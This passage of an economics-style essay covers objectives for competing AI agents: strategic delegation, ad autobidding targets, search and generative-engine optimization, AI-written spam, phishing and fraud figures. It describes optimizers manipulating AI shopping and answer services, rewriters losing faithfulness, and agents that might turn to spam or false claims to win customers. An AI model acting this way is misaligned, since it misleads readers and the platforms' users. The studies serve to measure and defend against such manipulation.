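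A firm can also make this commitment without giving its agent a relative objective. In the example, firm A could tell its agent to produce exactly 1/2 and stop. If B believes it, A earns the same 1/8, even though its agent's target is fixed and doesn't depend on B's results. A fixed target can also deter aggression. If A's agent always produces 1/3, B can't make it cut output, and B's most profitable choice is to produce 1/3 as well. The drawback, as Fershtman and Judd point out, is that a fixed quantity stops the manager from reacting when demand or costs change. A limited agent is therefore a good way to commit in a steady market but works poorly when the market is volatile, unless its owner can revise the target without seeming to back down.

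### When firms compete on price

In the Cournot example, B produces less when A produces more. When firms compete on price, a price cut by one usually leads the other to cut its price too. Fershtman and Judd show that this reverses the advice, so owners want their managers to be *less* aggressive than profit maximizers, because a high price encourages the rival to raise its own. Sklivas likewise finds that delegation moves price competition towards the result of collusion, and quantity competition towards that of perfect competition.

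Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells 100 units minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If both firms' agents maximize profit, each firm charges 66.7 and earns 4,444. If firm A's agent instead maximizes A's profit lead over firm B, it charges 50. B's agent, still maximizing profit, charges 62.5. A then earns 4,063 and B earns 3,906, so A beats its rival but earns 9 percent less than when both agents maximized profit. If both agents maximize their firm's lead, each firm charges 50 and earns 3,750.

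Many of the decisions that companies hand to software are about price, such as what to charge for a hotel room. For these decisions, a relative objective costs the company money even when its rival sees and believes it. The quantity model fits better where firms have to commit to capacity in advance, such as by building factories.

Fershtman and Judd show that owners gain less from distorting a manager's goal as the number of competitors grows, until they want the manager to pursue only profit. A monopolist wants the same, since it has no rival to influence. The argument for strategic delegation therefore applies to markets with a few large firms.

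An agent's learning speed can have similar effects to its goal. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose pricing algorithms start out charging mostly high prices and gradually learn to undercut each other. Each firm chooses how quickly its algorithm learns. Both algorithms always end up at the low price, so the firms can affect only how much they earn while prices fall.

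If undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, a firm always gains by learning faster, so the model has no equilibrium unless there is a technical maximum speed. If undercutting gains more against a rival that is already cheap, a fast learner speeds up the rival's price cuts as well as its own. In one numerical example, where the rival learns at speed 1, the firm does best at about 0.91. Limiting its learning speed can therefore make a firm money without any agreement between the firms, but customers pay higher prices. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues say that in ongoing work on zero-sum settings, firms always gain by learning faster. Two owners who judge success by their lead over each other are in a zero-sum setting, because one's lead is the other's deficit, so they would lose this reason to limit learning speed.

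### Contests inside one company

A company can also create a damaging contest among its own agents. *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly* (Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin, 2025) describes a firm with two plants that promises a fixed bonus to whichever manager earns the higher profit. The only way a manager can guarantee at least half the bonus is to produce half of the output at which price falls to cost. When both managers do this, neither plant makes a profit.

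The damage is smaller if the plants make different products. With the margins of the earlier example, if the two products are half as substitutable as identical ones, each plant would earn 0.125 under the bonus and 0.16 if the managers maximized profit. At 90 percent substitutability, the figures are 0.025 and 0.119. A company sets up much the same contest if it runs several sales agents in the same market and keeps copying the one with the highest profit. It would do better to judge the agents on their combined profit or give them separate customers.

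### Spite as a way to survive

Companies with aggressive goals might still outlast the others. The economist Milton Friedman argued that competition weeds out firms that don't behave like profit maximizers, but Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that this isn't true in general. A firm large enough to affect the market can give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors more, which Schaffer calls spiteful behaviour. This lowers the competitors' chances of survival more than the firm's own.

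For example, when firm A's agent seeks a lead and firm B is unaware of that goal, A's profit falls by 1/36 compared with ordinary competition, while B's falls by 1/18, twice as much. If investors put their money into whichever firm earned more, they would choose A. The same mechanism led imitators to copy big spenders in the lottery contest.

Whether spite is profitable depends on how firms fail. If each firm needs a profit of 0.10 to pay its debts, both could pay them with profits of 0.111, but A's aggression ruins both. If only the weaker firm has to leave the market, A survives and may then have the market to itself. A deployer whose rival has much less cash is closer to the second case, although losing money to remove a competitor may attract the attention of competition authorities.

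### Preparing for a hostile rival without trying to beat it

An agent can expect the worst from a rival and still care only about its own result. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, examine what happens when people apply two rules suited to zero-sum games to games where both sides can gain. A maximin player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while a minimax player picks the option that most limits the best result the opponent can achieve.

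In one of their games, two players choose among the same three options. The table shows how a player ranks each outcome, and a higher number is better. The same table applies to both players.

| A player who chooses | Other player chooses X | Other player chooses Y | Other player chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The worst outcome is 1 for X, 3 for Y and 4 for Z, so a maximin player chooses Z. Two such players get 6 each. The only Nash equilibrium without randomization is for both to choose Y, which gives them 5 each. The maximin players do better, although neither tries to respond to the other's likely choice.

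Across all symmetric games of this size, Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that neither cautious maximin play nor Nash play is better on balance. Minimax is less favourable, because if even one player uses it, the two can never both end up better off than in a Nash equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven treat the pursuit of a lead separately because it changes what a player wants, not just how the player tries to get it.

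Telling an agent to "assume the rival may do its worst" is very different from telling it to "keep the rival's profit down." The first instruction can protect the company and sometimes helps both sides, but the second needs a specific reason, such as a rival that is likely to give way.

### When an absolute objective earns more

A company that cares about profit should normally give its agent a profit goal if its rivals can't verify the agent's objective or doubt that it will last, if the firms compete mainly on price, or if there are so many competitors that none of them responds much to a single firm. It should also normally do so if the rival is likely enough to adopt an aggressive objective too. In the Cournot example, the threshold is a chance of about one in five.

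A profit goal can cover several years, so network effects and loyal customers aren't enough reason by themselves to tell an agent to beat its rivals. If a new customer brings in $300 this year and makes the service worth another $200 to the company later, the agent should spend up to $500 to win that customer, whether the customer comes from a rival or is new to the market. An agent told to beat its rivals would pay extra for a rival's customer. The $200 is hard to estimate, and an optimistic manager can justify almost any price war by guessing high enough, so the company needs to check the estimate against what earlier customers turned out to be worth.

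A profit goal also has drawbacks. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its strategy, and each agent maximizes its own firm's market value. The agents eventually predict the results of their choices almost perfectly, and profits can stay high. But the agents learn only from strategies they have tried, so they may miss a better one, and managers who are earning well have little reason to change strategy. A newcomer with a different business model could then surprise all of them. The company can guard against this by budgeting for experiments, without giving its agent the goal of beating rivals.

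All of this assumes that the deployer wants money. A party in an election or a bidder for a single indispensable contract gains little from coming second, even with a good result. An objective based on relative performance or the probability of winning describes their payoff accurately, and they may want to give up money to finish ahead.

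## Setting targets and budgets: automated bidding for advertisements

Online advertising is a large market in which software agents already compete under numerical limits. When someone searches for running shoes, the search engine auctions the ad space next to the results before the page loads. Advertisers used to set a bid for each search term by hand. Many now give an automated bidder a goal and a limit, and it calculates a bid for every auction.

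More than 80 percent of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, according to the company's undated page *Nespresso boosts direct-to-consumer revenue by leveraging AI-powered Search campaigns*. That figure counts advertisers, so automated bidding's share of spending could be quite different. Global spending on all kinds of advertising passed $1 trillion for the first time in 2024, according to the research firm WARC, as cited in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026).

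A conversion is an action that the advertiser wants from a customer, such as a purchase or a sign-up. If the advertiser sets a target cost per conversion of $10, the agent tries to get as many conversions as it can at an average cost of $10. Advertisers whose sales differ in size can instead set a target return on ad spend, which works the same way. A target of 500 percent, for example, means $5 of sales per dollar of advertising. A budget caps the total amount the agent may spend.

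### From a target to a bid

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, set out the problem that such an agent solves. Count each conversion at its target cost. With a target of $10, an ad space with a 5 percent chance of producing a conversion then has a value *v* of $0.50. If *p* is the price of an ad space, the agent chooses which ones to win in order to

maximize the total of *v*, provided that the total of *p* is no more than the total of *v*.

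The agent's costs appear only in the limit. As long as it stays within the limit, spending more doesn't count against it.

To turn this into a bid, let λ be the price of the constraint, meaning the extra value the agent could get if the advertiser let it overspend by one dollar. Winning an ad space adds *v* to the agent's total. It also changes the room left under the limit by *v* − *p*, which is worth λ(*v* − *p*) to the agent. The ad space is therefore worth winning if *v* + λ(*v* − *p*) is above zero, or in other words if

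*p* < *v* × (1 + λ)/λ.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid therefore determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so if it bids *v* × (1 + λ)/λ, it wins exactly the ad spaces that are worth winning. At λ = 1 it bids twice the value, and at λ = 0.1 eleven times the value. If a budget also restricts the agent, adding that constraint's multiplier, μ, to the denominator lowers the bid to *v* × (1 + λ)/(λ + μ).

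A real agent doesn't know λ in advance, but it can estimate λ from past data and correct the estimate as results come in, according to the survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024). The formula isn't optimal when winners pay their own bid, as they have on Google's ad exchange since 2019.

### Fifteen conversions for $140

An advertiser sets a target average of $10 per conversion and a budget too large to limit spending. Ten conversions are available at $4 each, five at $20 and twenty at $30. The agent buys the ten at $4 for a total of $40, which is $60 less than the target allows for ten conversions. Each $20 conversion uses $10 of that $60, so the agent buys all five and has 15 conversions for $140, an average of $9.33. It buys none at $30, because even one would raise the average to $10.63.

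If each customer is worth $12 to the advertiser before advertising costs, the first ten conversions earn a profit of $80. The other five cost $100 and bring in $60, which cuts the profit to $40. An advertiser that looks only at the average cost won't notice this loss, because the average of $9.33 is below both the target and the value of a customer.

The target limits the average cost per conversion but not the number of conversions. If another 100 conversions become available at $9, the agent buys them all. They lower the average enough for it to buy five of the $30 conversions too, so it ends up with 120 conversions for $1,190. With a budget of $100, it would have stopped at 13 in the original market, ten at $4 and three at $20. *Cost Per Action Constrained Auctions* (2018) also notes that the two limits are not equivalent. The spending that a target allows grows with every conversion,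 while a budget is fixed.

Rivals affect this agent only through prices. If a rival's bids raise the price of the ten cheap conversions to $8 each, the agent has room for only two more at $20 each, so it buys 12 for $120. It therefore buys less when competition increases, whereas an agent told to win a certain share of the auctions would have to pay more to keep that share.

In Google's system, the target is a level to reach as much as a maximum. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* explains that the software tries to keep the cost per conversion equal to the target. Some campaigns with tight budgets were paying less than their target, and Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* announced that this would change from August 17, 2026. In its example, a campaign with a $10 target that has been paying $5 per conversion will pay close to $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target.

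Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says the reason for the change is that results will be easier to predict when advertisers adjust their budgets, which the agent will still stay within. But for a campaign with a fixed budget of $100 a day, raising the average cost per conversion from $5 to $10 cuts conversions from 20 a day to 10. The agent in the example above would never do this, because it treats the target only as a maximum and buys the cheapest conversions first.

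Google also encourages advertisers to relax their limits. It recommends setting a daily budget comfortably above average spending. *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* promotes budgets that "capture demand, not cap it". Google (2025) reports that campaigns with flexible return targets get 19 percent more conversions on average. However, Google earns more when advertisers spend more, and the figure doesn't measure whether the extra conversions were profitable.

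### When every advertiser uses such an agent

An agent with slack can also take an ad space away from someone who values it much more. Suppose advertiser A values ad space X at $90 and Y at $11, while advertiser B has no use for X and values Y at $100. Nobody else wants X, so A gets it for free and has $90 of slack. A's agent then bids $121 for Y and wins it for $100, B's bid. This is within A's limit because the two spaces are worth $101 to A. B would have to pay $121 to win Y back, which is more than the $100 it is worth to B. The two spaces produce $101 of value when $190 was possible. If both agents had maximized profit, A would have bid only $11 for Y, and B would have won it.

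This example is a version of one by Aggarwal and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that the loss can't get much worse. When every agent in a second-price auction bids by the formula and none can do better by changing its own bids, the total value is at least half of the best possible. Value here means the most that each advertiser's limits would allow it to pay.

The platform gains from this kind of bidding, earning $100 in the example instead of the $11 it would earn if both agents maximized profit. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues notes more generally that when every agent reaches its limit, the platform's revenue equals the total value measured in this way. An advertiser that sets its target at exactly what a customer is worth would then make no profit, like the two maximizers in the Tullock contest at r = 2.

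The better outcome can also be stable. If B bids $105 for Y and A bids $50, B wins, and A can't afford to outbid it. Working out in advance whether a market has such an outcome can be very hard. Anagnostides and colleagues use a stricter definition of stability, in which agents keep raising their bids while they have slack. They show that deciding whether any stable outcome does even slightly better than half is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. Like the guarantee of one half, this result concerns the worst cases and doesn't measure how much value real ad markets lose.

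A platform that knows roughly what each ad space is worth to each advertiser can improve the guarantee. In *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021), Deng and colleagues add a boost to each bid. If the boost is *c* times what the space is worth to the bidder, the guarantee rises from one half to (*c* + 1)/(*c* + 2), which is two thirds for *c* = 1 and 90 percent for *c* = 8. In the example, a boost with *c* = 1 raises A's total for Y to $132 and B's to $200, so B wins. To beat B, A would have to pay $189, far more than its limit allows.

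The estimates don't have to be perfect. The survey describes work by Balseiro and colleagues on estimates that are at least a fraction γ of the true value and never exceed it. Combining boosts with minimum prices then guarantees (1 + γ)/2 of the best possible value, or 90 percent if γ is 0.8.

Bidding may also never settle. The survey covers work by Paes Leme and colleagues, who found that two agents can reach different outcomes depending on their starting bids, and that three can cycle forever. Gaitonde and colleagues nevertheless proved the guarantee of one half for agents with budgets that adjust their bids by a standard learning rule, whether or not the bidding settles. Lucier and colleagues obtained a similar result for agents that also have return targets.

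Researchers have begun to build bidders from language models. In *LBM*, Li, Cai and Lyu (2026) describe one developed with the Chinese video company Kuaishou. One model reasons about strategy in words, and a second combines language with numerical data to choose the bids. They train the reasoning model further on existing data, without live bidding, partly to reduce its hallucinations. *LangBP* (2026) applies language-guided reasoning to bidding and pricing together. A better bidder should find more conversions within the same limits, but its goal is the same. If the advertiser's target allows five unprofitable conversions at $20, a more capable agent will be better at finding them.

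### Declaring a false target

An advertiser might do better by giving its own agent a false budget or target. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that this is possible in both first-price and second-price auctions. When the advertiser declares a lower budget or target, its agent bids differently, rivals' agents respond, and the resulting prices can leave the advertiser better off. This resembles strategic delegation by owners to managers.

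Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that this test of honesty is too strict. Several outcomes can be stable for the same declared limits, and the test compares the worst outcome under an honest target with the best outcome under a false one. If an advertiser instead compares the two worst outcomes, or the two best, it never gains by understating its target cost in a second-price auction. For agents that bid the same multiple of value on every ad space, Liaw and Zhu prove this only for two advertisers. Their result covers targets but not budgets.

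Even without their result, an advertiser would have trouble profiting from a false target, because it would need to predict how its rivals' agents would respond. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that advertisers have little incentive to set a false target when competition for every ad space is intense.

Budgets help protect the market from such behaviour. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) study advertisers who choose strategically what to declare. If advertisers can declare budgets, any stable outcome in which nobody randomizes achieves at least half of the best possible value. If they can declare only a value per click or a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

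### Platforms that raise the minimum price

A reserve price is the lowest price at which the platform will sell. If the platform sees an advertiser's bid before setting the reserve price, it can set that price just below the bid. In the earlier example, an advertiser could bid the full $12 that a customer is worth to it and expect ten conversions at $4 each. If the platform raised the reserve price to just under $12, it would collect almost $120 instead of $40, and the advertiser's profit would fall from $80 to nearly nothing.

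Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, argue that a target gives the advertiser some protection, because a higher reserve price uses up the slack that pays for other conversions. With a target of $10, the platform earns $140 without a reserve price. A reserve price of $5 uses up the last of the slack and raises the platform's revenue to $150. But at $8 the agent can afford only 12 conversions, and revenue falls to $120.

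The advertiser can do better still by setting its target at $4. It then gets the ten cheap conversions and keeps its $80 profit, and the platform would lose the whole sale if it set a reserve price above $4. This works only if the advertiser knows the prices well, because even a small rise in the market price would leave it with no conversions.

The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that any platform does this. Mehta and Perlroth, who both work at Google, model a single round of bidding. They note that advertisers who bid repeatedly can run experiments to check on the platform, and that outside auditors can check it too.

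### Sales that would have happened anyway

Even an agent that meets its target exactly can waste money if it gets credit for sales it didn't cause. Google's software optimizes for the conversions the advertiser has chosen to record. For some campaigns, these include view-through conversions, in which a customer sees an ad, doesn't click on it and buys later. Some of these customers would have bought without the ad.

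Suppose five of the 15 customers in the example had already decided to buy. The agent still reports an average cost of $9.33, but the advertiser has paid $140 for ten extra customers, or $14 each. Its apparent profit of $40 is actually a loss of $20. The agent may even seek out such customers, because it bids more when a conversion is likely, and they are very likely to convert.

An advertiser can check for this by withholding its ads from a random group of people and seeing how many of them buy anyway. But the agents can distort such tests. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, find that second-price auctions among agents with return targets cause interference in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups. For example, if both groups share one target, a saving in one lets the agent spend more in the other. Giving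 each group its own campaign, target and budget would avoid this problem, though the groups could still affect each other through auction prices.

### Why a constraint is not a stopping point

Unlike a satisficer, a constrained agent still maximizes. It rules out every plan that breaks its limit, then picks the highest-scoring plan that remains. The table compares five instructions in the example market, where a customer is worth $12. The last column gives the number of conversions if another 100 become available at $9.

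| Instruction | Conversions | Spending | Profit | Conversions with 100 more on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get 10 conversions as cheaply as possible, then stop | 10 | $40 | $80 | 10 |
| Maximize profit | 10 | $40 | $80 | 110 |
| Maximize conversions at an average of $10 or less | 15 | $140 | $40 | 120 |
| The same, with a budget of $100 | 13 | $100 | $56 | 16 |
| Maximize conversions with a budget of $500 | 27 | $500 | −$176 | 61 |

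Only the first agent ignores the new opportunity, and doing so costs its owner $300 in profit. The two agents with budgets get more conversions than before, but neither can spend beyond its budget. The agent with only a target increases its spending more than eightfold.

The constrained agents can also bid more aggressively than a profit maximizer, which refuses any conversion that costs more than $12 even without a set limit. Aggarwal and colleagues describe constrained agents as "bidding infinity" and winning everything they are interested in when no limit holds them back. A mistake in setting the limit can therefore be very expensive. If someone types a target of $100 instead of $10, the agent in the example will buy everything on offer, including the twenty conversions at $30.

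The widespread use of these agents shows that companies will accept numerical limits on software that competes for them, even though advertising is partly positional spending. It is much weaker evidence that satisficers can compete. An advertiser gives up relatively little by setting a target, because the permitted spending rises with the results, whereas the effort cap of 10 in the lottery contest stayed the same whatever the rival did. A deployer that wants its agent to stop has to add a budget or a maximum number of conversions, and it should expect pressure to raise these limits whenever more customers are available.

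An automated bidder can also do only limited harm because it only places bids. Suppose a company told a more general agent to win as many customers as possible at an average cost of $10 each, and let it write the ads and contact people directly. The cost limit would not discourage spam or false claims, since both are cheap ways to win customers.

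## Recognising an escalating contest: search ranking, spam and fraud

An agent told to win customers cheaply can buy ads, but it can also write web pages that rank high in search results, where clicks are free. Only one page can rank first for a given search, though, and rivals' agents can write pages too. The contest may then escalate, with every side putting in more effort and ending up roughly where it began. A deployer needs to notice when this happens, because an agent with a fixed limit on effort can lose most of its visitors even if its own behaviour stays the same.

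### Signs of escalation

Suppose two shops compete for the same searches and get visitors in proportion to the number of pages they publish. At first, each publishes 10 pages a month and gets half the visitors. A year later, each publishes 40 and still gets half. If one shop had stayed at 10, it would now get a fifth. In an escalating contest like this one, both sides increase their effort without gaining on each other, and either would fall behind if it alone stopped doing so.

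A company needs to look for all three signs together, since each can have other causes. Effort also rises when a market grows, and shares also stay flat when nobody is trying. The hardest sign to check is what would happen if the company stopped, but it could test this by leaving a random tenth of its pages alone for six months while it updates the others. If the untouched pages sink and the updated ones only hold their rank, the updates are just keeping pace. Readers may still benefit if the updated pages answer questions that the old versions didn't.

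The two shops are equals who want the same thing. Spam and fraud set an attacker against a defender, who doesn't need to outrank anyone and may accept losing a little money each year. The effort needed to keep losses that low still depends on the attacker. Two shops could also both gain from a truce, but a bank can't expect fraudsters to agree to one.

### When a page costs almost nothing

Language models have made pages much cheaper to write, but competing sites may not save any money. In the lottery contest for a prize of 100, two maximizers spend 25 each whatever a unit of effort costs. If a page costs 1, each publishes 25 pages. If the cost falls to 0.01, each publishes 2,500, still spends 25 and still wins half the time. A company that tracks only its spending will therefore miss the escalation.

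An agent that may spend 25 can also publish 2,500 pages and still win half the time. If it may publish only 25 pages, its rival's best reply is to publish 475, and the agent wins 5 percent of the time. When costs fall, a limit on money therefore protects the agent's share of wins much better than a limit on output. But it doesn't prevent a flood of pages that readers and search engines have to sort through.

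The contest over search rankings began well before this. Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked product-review searches on several search engines for a year and found that high-ranking pages were more heavily optimized than others, and that changes to the ranking rules often reduced spam only temporarily.

In March 2024, Google added "scaled content abuse" to its spam policies, meaning the publication of many pages mainly to gain rank and not to help readers, whether people or software write them. If Google can detect such pages, the 2,500 become a liability, and an agent limited to 25 good ones is at less of a disadvantage. But the rule depends on the pages' purpose, which is harder to judge than their number.

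### Writing pages for AI answers

Many search services now answer a question in a few paragraphs and cite the pages they used. Rewriting a page to make it more prominent in these answers is called generative engine optimization.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI answer would cite a rewritten document earlier than the original. They collected about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, ranging from product descriptions to news and debates, and had a language model rewrite documents in various ways, such as adding quotations or simplifying the language.

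Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain. The most successful method added a summary for the language model at the top of the page. For retail products, it moved a page up by 0.36 places on average; 26 percent of pages rose, 13 percent fell and 61 percent stayed where they were. Placing a page first among the documents given to the model moved it up by 2.77 places. On these results, a company would have lost very little if its agent had refused to rewrite anything, but could have lost a lot by neglecting its ordinary search ranking.

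The gains also shrank as more pages used the same method, and were close to zero when all ten did, partly because ten pages can't all move up a list of ten. A result from changing a single page is therefore a poor guide to what a company will gain once its competitors have the same tool. The study also used small models that are now old, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found no significant gains with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

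A newer study, *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), found much larger effects. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues at the US bank Capital One trained a model to read all the pages competing for a query and choose a combination of 15 rewriting techniques for one of them. They scored each page by how many words of the answer cited it, giving more weight to earlier sentences. With five pages per query and none rewritten, a page scored about 20 of the 100 points, an equal share. They then varied the number of rivals that rewrote their pages from zero to four.

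| Treatment of the page | Score if no rival rewrites | Average score across all levels of rival rewriting | Faithfulness to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 20.0 | 18.0 | 8.3 |
| Shortened | 23.4 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Rewritten by AgenticGEO, an earlier automated method | 28.0 | 25.2 | 6.7 |
| Rewritten by the model that reads its rivals | 32.6 | 29.9 | 4.9 |

The average for the unchanged page includes the case in which no rival rewrites. Without that case, the average falls to about 17.5, so the page lost roughly an eighth of its visibility by staying the same while rivals rewrote. When all four rivals rewrote, pages that used any single technique scored below 20, so despite their effort, their owners were worse off than if nobody had rewritten anything.

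The model that reads its rivals lost the least, with its score falling 11 percent between no competition and full competition. But its rivals used older methods and didn't respond to it. If all five pages used the new model, they would again average about 20.

The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. Puerto and colleagues look at the order of citations because, they argue, the number of words about a page doesn't show whether the model prefers it. The newer study also searched far more combinations of techniques. Both relied on simulated rivals, so neither shows how much traffic a real company would lose.

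An agent might sacrifice faithfulness to the original page in order to win. Sourirajan and colleagues told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or figures, yet the most successful method still had the lowest faithfulness score. They note that the score measures departure from the original page, so it also penalizes true additions. A deployer can still use it to set a limit. An agent that only shortens pages cuts the text by about half and remains nearly as faithful as the original. It does about nine points worse than the best method but still better than a site that changes nothing.

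A site can limit its agent's methods in this way, but it can't control its rank. The goal "stay in first place" commits the agent to as much effort as it takes to beat its rivals. An agent can finish the task "keep every page accurate, short and up to date" each month, but the site's owner has to accept the resulting rank.

### When the platform changes the rules

Unlike the sites, the company that runs the answering service can change what its model rewards. *E-GEO* (2025) tested this in online shopping by exposing AI shopping services to 14 kinds of manipulation and to an optimizer that tried to manipulate them unnoticed. The researchers then added a short instruction telling the service's model to flag questionable content. Open manipulation became a disadvantage, and the optimizer tended to drift towards ordinary, non-manipulative prose.

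This result is encouraging because the sites' agents didn't need any new limits. They kept optimizing, but honest descriptions now worked better. The optimizer could still beat every hand-written rule for improving a product page, so sellers would have a reason to keep using optimizers. A change like this makes the contest less harmful but may not end it.

It may also start a new contest between the platform and the optimizers. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) lists recent work on optimizers that compete with one another, on detecting optimized pages and on defending against them. Progress in any of these areas gives somebody a reason to improve the others.

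### Machine-written spam

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda analysed unwanted and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. By the end of that period, according to Channel Insider, AI was involved in 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to pay.

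Nobody knows for certain who wrote any particular email, so researchers assumed that people had written those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). They used these emails to measure how often their detector mislabelled human writing as AI-generated. Barracuda benefits from alarm about spam because it sells protection against it, but the ACM Internet Measurement Conference accepted the study, according to Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025).

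The 51 percent is the share of spam written by AI, so it would rise without any escalation if spammers sent the same number of messages and merely stopped writing them by hand. The data also come from messages that Barracuda's systems caught, so they can't show whether more spam is getting through. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers mostly use AI to get past filters and reduce mistakes in their writing. His adviser, Asaf Cidon, said that nobody needed to worry about AI-written spam yet, as long as it remained text.

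A company that wants to know whether its contest with spammers is escalating has to record how many spam messages it is sent and how much its filter costs, because the number that reach employees may stay the same. Suppose spammers send 10,000 messages a month and the filter catches 99 percent, so 100 get through. If spammers send 100,000 a month the next year, 1,000 will get through unless the filter improves to 99.9 percent. If it does improve, employees will still see 100 messages and may conclude that nothing has changed.

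### What the fraud figures show

Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, up 26 percent from $16.6 billion in 2024 (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). Complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597 (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*). The average loss per complaint therefore rose only about 7 percent, to $20,700, and most of the increase in total losses came from the larger number of complaints.

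The FBI also counted AI-related losses for the first time, reporting $893 million across 22,364 complaints (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The table compares these losses with the totals.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Reported losses | Losses linked to AI | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
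| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | Over $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low. The spam study provides some support for this, since it detected AI in 14 percent of business email compromise messages, while victims linked only 1 percent of their losses to AI. Victims usually can't tell who wrote an email. But the percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of messages rather than of money lost, and the AI-written messages may have been less successful.

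Victims in AI-related complaints lost nearly $40,000 on average, almost twice the overall average. Investment fraud, where losses tend to be large, made up 71 percent of the AI-related losses but only 41 percent of all losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal. Some victims of AI-related fraud would also have lost their money to a scam without AI.

These figures can't show an escalation, because they leave out what fraudsters and their targets spent. Rising losses might mean that attackers are getting ahead, that more people do their banking online, or that more victims report crimes. The figures for AI-related losses cover only one year, so they can't show a trend yet. Security companies' forecasts can't replace the missing data, because they are predictions from firms that sell fraud protection.

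### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Experiments on people suggest that attackers benefit most when AI makes personalised messages cheap. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared phishing emails written by people and by language models within one large organisation, and found them about equally effective. Of 684 people who received a machine-written email, 35 entered data on the fake site it linked to. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested messages tailored to each of 7,700 participants. These drew almost three times as many clicks as generic messages written by either people or machines, and the tailoring cost very little.

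Lowering the cost of an attack makes it worth attempting even when it rarely succeeds. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $1,000. If a personal message costs $1 to prepare, the fraudster breaks even when one message in 1,000 succeeds. If it costs one cent, one in 100,000 is enough. To make the attack unprofitable, the defender would then have to push the success rate below one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000.

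Defenders also use AI, but most of the evidence for it comes from laboratory tests. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector that recognized 98.96 percent of machine-written phishing emails. Another detector, tested on 333 such emails, scored 91 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. It remained unclear how well that detector would do on emails written by people.

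Comparing these results with the click rates can't show who is winning, because the test emails are fixed, while a real attacker can change a message after a filter blocks it. There is stronger evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper and more persuasive than that it improves defence in practice. But some defences don't depend on spotting a fake. If a company confirms every change to a supplier's bank details by calling a number it already has on file, a better-written email doesn't help the fraudster. An agent can follow such a rule without having to improve each time attackers do.

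### How much fraud a defender can accept

Few companies try to eliminate fraud completely, because at some point another dollar of protection saves less than a dollar. An agent that keeps fraud below a set limit is therefore often good enough, though the limit has to take account of the attacker.

In an invented example, a company's annual fraud losses, in millions of dollars, equal the strength of the attack divided by what the company spends on defence. At a strength of 4, the cheapest policy is to spend $2 million and lose $2 million. The strength then rises to 16:

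| The company's rule | Spending | Losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep spending at $2 million | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Keep losses at $2 million | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Minimize the total cost | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |

Both fixed rules cost $2 million a year more than necessary. With a fixed budget, losses grow too large, while with a fixed loss target, the agent spends too much on protection. A limited agent works well here if someone reviews its limit when the attacks change. An outdated limit would be ruinous in an all-pay contest, but it isn't in this example. A defender that could be ruined by its first loss, such as a company that keeps all its money in one account, has much less room to accept a fixed loss rate.

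Defenders may also compete with one another. If fraudsters choose the easiest target, a bank is safe only while other banks are easier to defraud. When those banks improve their defences, the limit set for its agent can stop being adequate even though the fraudsters have not become more capable. This is one reason to base the limit on the bank's own losses, and to watch those losses closely, instead of copying the industry's average spending.

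### When a letter stops telling an employer anything

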